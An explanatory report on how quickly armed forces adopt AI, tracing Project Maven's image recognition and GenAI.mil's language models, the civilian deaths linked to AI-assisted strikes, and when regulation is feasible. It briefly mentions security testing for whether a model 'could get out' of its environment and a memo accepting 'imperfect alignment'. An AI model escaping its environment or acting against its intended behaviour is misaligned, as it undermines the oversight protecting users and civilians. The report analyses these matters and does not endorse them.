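# How soon military and surveillance uses follow advances in AI, and when they can be regulated

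## What is being measured: four dates and a window

Armed forces, police and intelligence services adopt new artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities after a delay. Once a company or research group shows that software can do something useful, a state body has to fund it, fit it to its own data and equipment, and train people to use it. The delay has ranged from weeks to more than a decade. Its length matters to lawmakers and diplomats because many of them think rules on a technology are easiest to agree on before its use becomes routine.

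Published estimates of the delay differ widely. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that battlefield AI now appears within months, or even weeks, of becoming technically feasible. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the average time for the most expensive US weapon programmes to deliver a capability at more than 12 years in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Both figures can be right, because they measure from different starting events to different end events.

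### The AI abilities and their uses

Image recognition is software's ability to identify what a picture shows. It relies on deep learning, in which a program called a neural network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first layers of such a network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces or objects. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Armed forces want image recognition mainly because drones and satellites record more video than analysts can watch, and software that marks vehicles and buildings shortens the search. Police want it to match faces from street cameras to photographs on file.

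A large language model learns from a very large body of text and can then generate, translate or summarise text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, the US Department of Defense, or Department of War under its newer name, wants to use the models for planning, logistics, administration, acquisition and other routine work. Intelligence staff have more reports than they can read and want summaries of them, and police investigators have much the same problem with case files.

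Both abilities can be parts of larger systems. A decision-support system gathers information and suggests targets, plans or priorities to the people who decide. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it.

Who can obtain a model depends on how its maker releases it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many different tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations make them, and an army that wants one usually needs a contract with a company. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. A ministry, a battalion or an enemy can install it without asking the developer, but would still need computers and people who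 know how to use it.

### Four dates

The capability date is when someone first publicly showed an AI ability at a useful level. Programme start is when an armed force, police force or intelligence service formally began work to use that ability. First fielding is when the ability first reached operational users, whether or not it helped them. Routine use is a stage rather than a single day, in which many units rely on the ability in ordinary operations. The adoption lag is the time from the capability date to one of the three later dates, and is undefined until one is chosen.

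Suppose a laboratory publishes a program in 2010 that identifies a vehicle from the sound of its engine. In 2011 an army opens a funded office to build the program into a battlefield sensor. One battalion takes the first sensors on deployment in 2014. They work badly in wind, so the army redesigns them and rewrites its training, and by 2020 most brigades rely on them during ordinary patrols.

| Event | Year | Adoption lag |
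|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2010 | – |
| Programme start | 2011 | 1 year |
| First fielding | 2014 | 4 years |
| Routine use | 2020 | 10 years |

A minister who boasts of a one-year response and an auditor who complains of a ten-year delay are describing the same history, measured between different dates. In this case, first fielding came three years after the programme started. GAO's 12-year average covers roughly the same stage, from programme start to initial capability, and excludes any time before the programme existed.

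Much of the apparent disagreement over present-day AI also disappears once the dates being compared are specified. Kreps's leading example of speed is Project Maven, the US programme that applied image recognition to drone video, which went from training its algorithms to live operational use in under a year. That interval ends at first fielding. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's adoption of AI, among them cultural inertia, testing requirements and the difficulty of integrating new systems with old ones. Most of them slow the long stretch between first fielding and routine use.

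US procurement officials use two similar milestones. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a system reaches initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can operate and maintain it, and full operational capability when all of them do. Initial operational capability is stricter than first fielding, because a unit can have equipment that it cannot yet maintain. Full operational capability means that every intended unit could use the system, but it doesn't show how much any of them relies on it.

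The capability date is the hardest of the four to fix. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* points out that AI abilities may keep growing, with no single moment when a military could say that a new capability had arrived. What counts as "a useful level" is therefore a judgement, and changing it changes every lag. If the sound program of 2010 worked only in a quiet field, and a version that could cope with traffic noise came in 2012, the lags in the table become minus one, two and eight years. A negative lag means that the army began work before anyone had publicly shown that the idea was practical.

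Routine use raises a different problem, because a count of users doesn't show how much they use a system. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, dates the opening of GenAI.mil, the US military's chatbot website, to December 2025, which gives a clear date for that platform's first fielding. The site began with a version of Google's Gemini that had a security authorization (official approval to run on a government network of a given secrecy level) for controlled unclassified information. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that the site had drawn more than 1.7 million unique users by the end of August 2026, but a unique user may have opened it only once. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024,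 but that use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The essay calls the spread of a technology through society "diffusion" and distinguishes it from the invention of a method and from one person's or firm's decision to adopt that method.

### What resembles adoption

Governments announce far more than they field. In August 2023 the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme meant to give troops multiple thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that hundreds had arrived, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the department had contracted for thousands more. Treating the announced or contracted systems as adopted would have overstated adoption roughly tenfold. The department's later AI strategy set a deadline of July 2026 for first demonstrations of its priority projects, which the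 department missed, according to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks.

Even delivery can be a misleading sign of adoption. After eight years and three acquisition efforts, the US Army has bought an augmented-reality headset for close combat but has not adopted it. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), manufacturers produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, though some may be used in tests.

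Trials are harder to separate from operational use. During Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, allied forces used a program called ConductorOS to combine sensor data for commanders. Kreps warns that results from such exercises can overstate readiness for battle, where an enemy jams and deceives. NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the US Air Force offered to its staff before GenAI.mil existed, is a harder case. An interviewee in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* likens it to a simulator that happens to hold some live data. People who did real work on it were still operational users, so the experiment and the official platform need separate dates.

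Soldiers also adopt tools without permission. In the 1990s they carried commercial GPS receivers that had bypassed standard training and maintenance. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram, and by September 2024 the government had banned Telegram on state-issued devices for fear that Russian forces could exploit it. Kreps calls this "shadow" use and expects units to turn to public AI services in the same way. Small Wars Journal quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, as saying of ChatGPT, "Chat and I are really close lately". His use is neither a programme start nor a fielding by the Army, but it shows that an ability can reach the people who run a force well before the force has a policy on it. Informal use therefore needs its own date wherever one is known.

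Updates to a system already in service are also easy to confuse with adoption. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, pushed new features to units in days. That is the time between two versions, and it excludes the months or years it took to build Delta and persuade units to depend on it.

### Gaps in the record

Even with the dates defined, secrecy distorts them in the public record. Kreps concedes that public information on battlefield AI is limited, and The Washington Times (2025) notes that the exact number of Replicator systems in the field is classified. Sometimes a use becomes known only through the press. The notes to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), for example, cite a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the raid on Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro.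 When a news report supplies the date of first fielding, the real date is the same or earlier, so the lag can look longer than it was. Secrecy can also hide an ability that an intelligence service had before any laboratory showed it in public, which would make the true lag shorter still.

Failures distort the figures in the other direction, because an ability that no force adopts has no adoption date and drops out of the sample. If armies field six of ten abilities after an average of three years and abandon the other four, the three-year average describes only the six and doesn't measure the chance of success. Such failures are common. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a US rapid-acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that some programmes on the pathway are ending without producing anything the military can field.

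The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on its authors' list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, including criminal risk prediction. Most still use decades-old statistical methods, and none uses the newest machine-learning methods. A history that starts from the systems police and courts now use will therefore miss methods they have not adopted.

The third distortion is that recent cases look fast because only their early stages have happened. An ability first shown in January 2023 cannot have a lag of more than four years by December 2026. In the invented case above, an observer in 2014 would have recorded four years to first fielding and could not have known that routine use was six years away. An average of all the completed lags on record would include slow and fast cases from old technologies but only fast ones from new technologies. Statisticians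 call this right-censoring. GAO describes a similar problem in several large programmes, which have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates, so the 12-year average will probably rise once they acknowledge the delay. The remedy is to compare old and new technologies over the same pair of dates, and to enter an unfinished case as "more than three years so far" instead of leaving it out.

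### A window for regulation

The dates matter to rule-makers because of an argument the British scholar David Collingridge made in 1980. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it does or will do harm while they can still change it. But a technology tends to become harder to change as its harms become known. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution from lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, change was slow and expensive.

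A window for regulation is the period in which drafters know enough to write a rule and it is still politically possible to adopt it. The window opens once they know what the use is, what harm it does and which restriction would reduce that harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of acting before or after this point as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may fix ineffective measures in place and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

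A technology can be regulated before its consequences are fully known. Croy objects that Collingridge treated ignorance of those consequences as nearly total, when some are easier to predict than others. The consequences of electric cars, for example, were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Police who arrest the wrong person after a faulty face match are repeating an old kind of mistake, and a legislator can understand it without understanding neural networks. It also matters who has the knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* warns that United Nations talks on military AI could lose touch with how armed forces actually use it. The facts needed to draft rules may then be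 known only inside defence ministries.

The late edge of the window depends on entrenchment, the growth of budgets, habits, suppliers and military dependence that makes a use hard to restrict. Collingridge traced entrenchment to interdependence, because changing a technology that others rely on means changing them all. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in its continuation. Both processes begin before routine use, since contractors and programme offices have a stake from the start of a programme, although a force can still give up a few trial units more easily than a system its war plans depend on. Design also affects how quickly a use becomes entrenched. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall Collingridge's view that a system of many small units leaves more options open than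 a few very large ones.

Relations between states can also close the window for treaties, whatever the state of the technology. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) links independent inspection of arms agreements to a period of mutual trust that lasted from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism ended.

The window never opens if a use becomes entrenched before its harms are clear. A pre-emptive rule, which governments adopt before the use it restricts has become routine, does not always fall inside the window, because it can come too early, while its drafters are still guessing at the harms. A rule adopted after the use has become routine can still fall inside the window if the forces concerned could do without that use.

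Writers on military AI seldom say whether they mean the opening or the closing of the window for regulation. Interviewed for Höller's *AI regulators fear getting drowned out by hype of wars* (2024), the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt went by the diplomatic calendar. He said that the window for preventive action on autonomous weapons would have closed if states had agreed nothing by 2026, the target year for a United Nations agreement. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) describes the window as already closing, because armed forces are building AI into their systems and institutions in ways that are hard to reverse. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues thought that humanity might only be approaching a window, because the risks were becoming visible enough to prompt governments to act.

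## First fielding and routine use: image recognition in military targeting

Project Maven, the US image-recognition programme that Kreps cites as an example of speed, reached its first users quickly, but routine use took most of a decade. The public record of the programme is unusually detailed, and much of the detail comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book draws on hundreds of interviews. Official papers are scarce. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of the book, notes that the programme's budget is classified and that reporters have for years been unable to get documents about it under freedom-of-information law.

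### From a photograph contest to a drone feed

The capability date is autumn 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest had to name the main object in a photograph. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right answer for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with about 74% for the nearest rival.

The US military had an obvious use for the method. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2024) recalled that seven-person teams working seven days a week could process about 15% of the drone footage, and the other 85% "just was thrown out". But the Pentagon set up no comparable effort for four and a half years. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, pushed for one. His colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular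 object appeared, impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who ordered the creation of Project Maven in April 2017.

The 2012 date is the more useful capability date here, because counting from it shows how long a publicly known method took to reach an armed force. There is also a case for using the later demonstration, since contest photographs mostly show one large object from close by, while drone video shows small objects from above, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. The lag to programme start would then be some months instead of four and a half years.

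Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a founding team of six people, none of them an expert in AI. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the models. The team built its own computing clusters, because the department had nothing suitable, and gave unfinished versions to drone analysts for comment. The first algorithms reached analysts working on missions against the Islamic State group in early December 2017. Manson places the first fielding in Somalia by the end of that year, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, cites the book for a December start in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. The accounts differ on places but agree on the month, which puts first fielding less than eight months after the order.

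Allen and Manson disagree more about what the first users thought of the software. Allen, writing within weeks of the launch, reported strong praise from analysts and called the project an "incredible success". According to Manson, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. After help from a contractor, they found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, and in one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Its detections were still wrong more than half the time. Allen and Manson may be describing different units, but Manson's account is the better guide to how useful the early software was, because she had years of hindsight and Allen had only the first reactions.

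With an error rate above half, the software was still useful for some tasks. If it scans video that nobody would otherwise watch, an analyst can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, and a correct alert shows them something they would have missed. A false alarm is far more harmful during a raid, when people are about to shoot.

In 2018 Maven spread to over 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though many intended users remained reluctant to use it. In the same period, more than 3,000 employees of Google, which had supplied some of the early algorithms, signed an open letter against the work and several engineers resigned, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google then chose not to renew its contract and published a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

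Maven lost a supplier when Google withdrew, but the project continued. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to step in, and Palantir, which builds software for combining data, became the main contractor. One member of the Maven team later argued that Google's resistance had delayed the use of AI on drone feeds, and that without the delay, the ten civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul would have lived. Nobody can test that claim. Google dropped its promise less than seven years after making it.

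### How the system works

Maven refers to both a set of image-recognition models and a platform that displays their results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, took charge of the models in January 2023. Palantir built the platform, which the Pentagon calls Maven Smart System. Early users worked without the platform and fed detections into whatever software they already used to watch drone video.

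*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer Allen co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system is used. A model scans a live drone or satellite feed and draws a yellow box around anything that may be a target. The platform puts the detection on a map with other intelligence, such as radar and intercepted signals. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources. A user checks the detection and selects it. The software then lists the weapons available nearby and proposes a ranking based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface.

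Much of the gain comes from having everything on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the job used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Cukor estimated that staff had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Stanley wrote in his testimony to a congressional subcommittee (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026) that the best image-recognition models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". That helps explain why the models were poorly received in 2017, when they arrived without the software that later made them convenient to use. Cukor began work on a dedicated platform only in 2018.

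More recently, Palantir added a large language model that lets staff question the system in ordinary sentences and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude did this work until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its removal.

Maven is a decision-support system because a person approves each strike. The value of that approval depends on how much time and attention the person gives it. One officer described to Manson agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded the system's use as commander of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, readily agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to be automated eventually.

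### From first fielding to routine use

The 18th Airborne Corps, based in North Carolina, began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by May, after some technical trouble, the corps was frequently using the platform to send Ukraine "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting. Each one typically gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps shared 70 targets with Maven's help, and on its record day it shared 267.

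Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian harm in war, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered the models, and that their accuracy could fall below 30% in deserts with shifting terrain. Five years after the order that created Maven, one corps depended on it in a war in which another country's army did the firing.

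On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, later told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify them. This was the first time the US military had publicly linked particular strikes to Maven.

The number of users grew steeply after that. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports over 20,000 active users, four times the number in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 in the month after the strikes. According to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the platform had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. The earlier figures count users of the NGA's tools and the later ones users of Palantir's platform,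 so comparing them gives a poor estimate of growth. Even 100,000 is a small share of the more than three million people to whom Stanley wants to extend the system.

Published accounts give two dates for Maven's official status as a "program of record" because they refer to different parts of Maven. A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's formal budget and acquisition system, which protects it better from year to year than an experiment. In Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs* (2023), Maven's director gives the date as 7 November 2023. CSIS dates the decision to a memo that Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote on 9 March 2026. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* explains that the 2023 status covered the geospatial intelligence work at the NGA, while the 2026 decision extends to a programme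 for the whole department. Feinberg's memo set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the 2026 fiscal year, for moving the platform to its new status.

The two dates are better evidence of how entrenched the programme had become than of when it started or when units came to rely on it. It had been running since 2017. Allen put the project's price in 2017 at about $70 million. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for the Smart System and one companion platform.

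| Event | Date | Time since AlexNet | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet wins ImageNet (capability date) | Autumn 2012 | – | – |
| Order creates Project Maven (programme start) | April 2017 | 4½ years | – |
| Algorithms reach analysts and operators (first fielding) | December 2017 | 5 years | Under 8 months |
| One corps regularly sends targets to Ukraine | May 2022 | 9½ years | 5 years |
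| Strikes in Iraq and Syria | February 2024 | 11 years | Nearly 7 years |
| Iran war begins | February 2026 | 13 years | Nearly 9 years |

Routine use probably began in 2025, between the last two rows of the table, about eight years after the order and more than twelve after AlexNet. In early 2024 Maven had a few thousand users and one corps that clearly depended on it. By mid-2025 it was available to every US service and regional command, and the NGA was producing AI-generated intelligence so regularly that it had written a standard label for it. Maven had reached its first users eight months after the order, but for most of the time between then and routine use, the Pentagon could have given it up without losing much.

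### Targets per day

Most claims about Maven's output come from people who built, ran or bought it. An NGA official whom Manson does not name said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS says the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before the Smart System, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Applying the official's multipliers to that limit gives 1,000 targets a day with image recognition and 5,000 with a language model as well. The 5,000 figure therefore relies on one anonymous official's estimate of how fast staff can work, and the number of targets an air force can hit also depends on aircraft and munitions.

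In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, held in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said that one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Kreps's warning about exercises applies to both results.

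The widely repeated figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour is a goal for Maven, though Airwars reports it as something the system can do. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that Army leaders were "trying to leverage Maven to meet a new vision" of that rate, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision.

Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. In Arquilla (2026), *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla takes 500 a day for the opening weeks and calculates that this left just under three minutes for each target. His calculation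 assumes that staff handled targets one at a time around the clock. Teams working in parallel could have spent longer on each target, so the figure is a rough guide to the pressure on reviewers.

Stanley also testified that Maven compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. The two statements presumably refer to different stages of the work. Matching a weapon to a detection may take seconds while people still spend hours deciding what to attack.

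More strikes did not achieve US aims in the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House by July that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla blames the US Air Force's attachment to a high tempo of operations.

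A slower bombing campaign might have failed as well, so the outcome doesn't show that Maven worked badly. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. But the objection does make heavy use weaker evidence of military benefit. Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether the technology works and offered the number of targets as proof, but that number measures how much the armed forces used the system.

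### Civilian deaths and the missing record

A US weapon killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq during the strikes of February 2024, when it hit a parked car a few metres from him. The Department of Defense later acknowledged that it had killed one civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars identified him and, in March 2026, reported the admission together with Moore's statement that Maven had helped to find the targets. On this evidence, his appears to be the first civilian death that the US military has acknowledged causing in an AI-assisted strike.

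The military disputes the connection, though not consistently. A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 Moore had described. Central Command could not, or would not, say which of its strikes had used AI, and the evidence doesn't establish that an algorithm picked out the car.

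Airwars compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Project Maven arrived there and the two years after. Strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose only from about 0.4 to 0.5. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously required a much higher degree of certainty. In addition, the first operators in Somalia had disconnected the software. The figures therefore do not support the claim that AI made strikes safer, but they are not enough to establish that it made them deadlier.

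In 2019, during the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in a strike on it, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He says that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it had not determined whether the passengers were enemies, and the commander had little time to find out.

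On the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Arquilla says the data predated the school, which was next to a Revolutionary Guard site. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. If these reports are right, the strike relied on old information that nobody had rechecked. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that people made this kind of mistake long before AI and that AI can speed it up.

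Evidence of harm has emerged much more slowly than the technology has spread. Maven's part in the 2019 strike became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, and Airwars tied al-Rawi's death to the system two years after it happened. By then the platform had tens of thousands of users and the Pentagon was making it a permanent programme. Lewis proposes that armed forces assess each operation's effects afterwards and ask suppliers for features that help prevent civilian harm, which he says they rarely do.

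## Access and integration: language models in military analysis and planning

Language models reached US military users about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, whereas image recognition took five years to get from AlexNet to its first drone analysts. The 18 months covers only access, which corresponds to first fielding and means that approved users can open a model on the force's own network. Routine use depends on integration, the slower work of connecting the model to the force's data and software and changing how staff write reports, orders and plans.

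### Reaching the networks

The capability date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, because ChatGPT was the first fluent language model that people without technical training used in large numbers. A date of 2020 is also defensible, since OpenAI's GPT-3 could already produce fluent text then, and counting from that year would add about two and a half years to each lag below.

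The Pentagon's formal response began in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, created Task Force Lima to study the uses and risks of generative AI for the department. In June 2024, the Air Force's research laboratory gave staff a chatbot called NIPRGPT. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NIPRGPT had 80,000 users after three months and 700,000 by the time it closed in December 2025.

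Claude also reached classified networks in 2024, though the month is unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says the company has supported the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company on US classified networks, but does not make clear whether its models were already on those networks in June. Business Wire's November 2024 press release *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* announced that Claude had become available inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud, in an environment approved for Impact Level 6.

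Impact levels are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers classified data up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Classified access to Claude therefore began between 18 and 24 months after ChatGPT's release.

A limited group of cleared staff had a frontier model more than a year before most of the department had an official one. This was partly because Palantir and Amazon already held the level 6 approval, so Claude went into a hosting environment that had passed review. GenAI.mil followed on 9 December 2025. A small Pentagon unit called the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell drove the launch, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office.

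| Event | Date | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT (capability date) | November 2022 | – |
| Task Force Lima (programme start) | August 2023 | 8 months |
| NIPRGPT opens (first fielding, unclassified) | June 2024 | 18 months |
| Claude reaches classified networks | June–November 2024 | 18–24 months |
| Contract for the planning tool Thunderforge | March 2025 | 27 months |
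| GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | December 2025 | 3 years |
| ChatGPT reaches GenAI.mil | August 2026 | 3¾ years |

ChatGPT itself, the product that started the clock, came last.

### The 30-day order

A month after GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shorten the lag with a memo of 9 January, issued as the strategy of the Department of War (2026). He told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and told staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

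Gemini 3.1 Pro is the cleaner test of the order because Google was already on the platform. Commercial customers got the model in February 2026 and GenAI.mil users got it in late April, eight weeks later, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, presented this as fast and credited Google's decision to secure its ordinary commercial cloud for government use instead of building separate data centres. Eight weeks was still nearly twice what the order allowed. Users had worked with a preview version for several weeks beforehand, so some may have had the model close to the deadline.

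ChatGPT took much longer. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that it would add ChatGPT to the platform (Harper, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*, 2026). In June an OpenAI manager predicted a launch in early July (Nextgov, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). The military version, ChatGPT Mil, opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, went live the same day, although the Pentagon had signed an agreement for it around the time the platform opened in December.

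The 203 days show that the order has not removed the wait for a company whose product the department has not yet approved for that use. They don't directly measure how far the department missed Hegseth's 30-day target, because that target runs from a model's public release, while the 203 days run from an announcement and include the work of bringing a new supplier onto the platform.

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes the work done in such months, relying mainly on a former defence official who took part in similar tests. Controlled unclassified information cannot go into a commercial chatbot, so engineers build a separate version. They find computing capacity, record each user's security conditions, compile the data the model will use and try to anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment. The National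 Security Agency, which specialises in codes and electronic spying, then looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out.

Some of the wait for ChatGPT Mil had little to do with the safety of the underlying models. On 25 June Amazon announced that OpenAI models on its government cloud had approval for levels 4 and 5 (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). A Pentagon office with its own programmers could therefore build on an OpenAI model for the same grade of data 67 days before ChatGPT Mil opened. Those 67 days presumably went on fitting ChatGPT to the platform and finishing its own checks.

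The department is trying to shorten the security authorization process. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents write some of the paperwork. An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. The pilot could save a good deal of writing, but it does not replace testing a system by trying to break into it.

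### What a 203-day delay costs

The effect of such delays can be estimated from the work of METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task a leading model can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's score is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

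The length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or about every 110 days. If that continues, then *d* days after a force freezes a frontier model, the best models can handle tasks 2^(*d*/110) times as long as the frozen one can.

| Delay | Example | Frontier task length ÷ frozen model's |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Limit set by the order | 1.2 |
| 56 days | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 |
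| 203 days | ChatGPT | 3.6 |

METR's highest time-horizon estimate for public models on its newer, harder tasks is 27 hours, or more than three working days. A model 203 days behind would have a time horizon of about seven and a half hours, or one working day.

The example assumes that the version was at the frontier on 9 February and that nobody updated it before 31 August. If OpenAI switched to a newer model just before the launch, most of the gap disappears. In that case, the users' loss was 203 days without ChatGPT, during which they could still use Gemini. The example also assumes a steady pace. With a doubling time of seven months, the ratio after 203 days would be 1.9 instead of 3.6.

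METR's tasks are largely software work, whereas people mostly use GenAI.mil to draft, search and summarise. A model's ability to work alone for 27 hours is of little use to someone who can use it only through a chat window. For many of these users, connecting the model to their work may matter more than keeping it up to date.

### What users still cannot do

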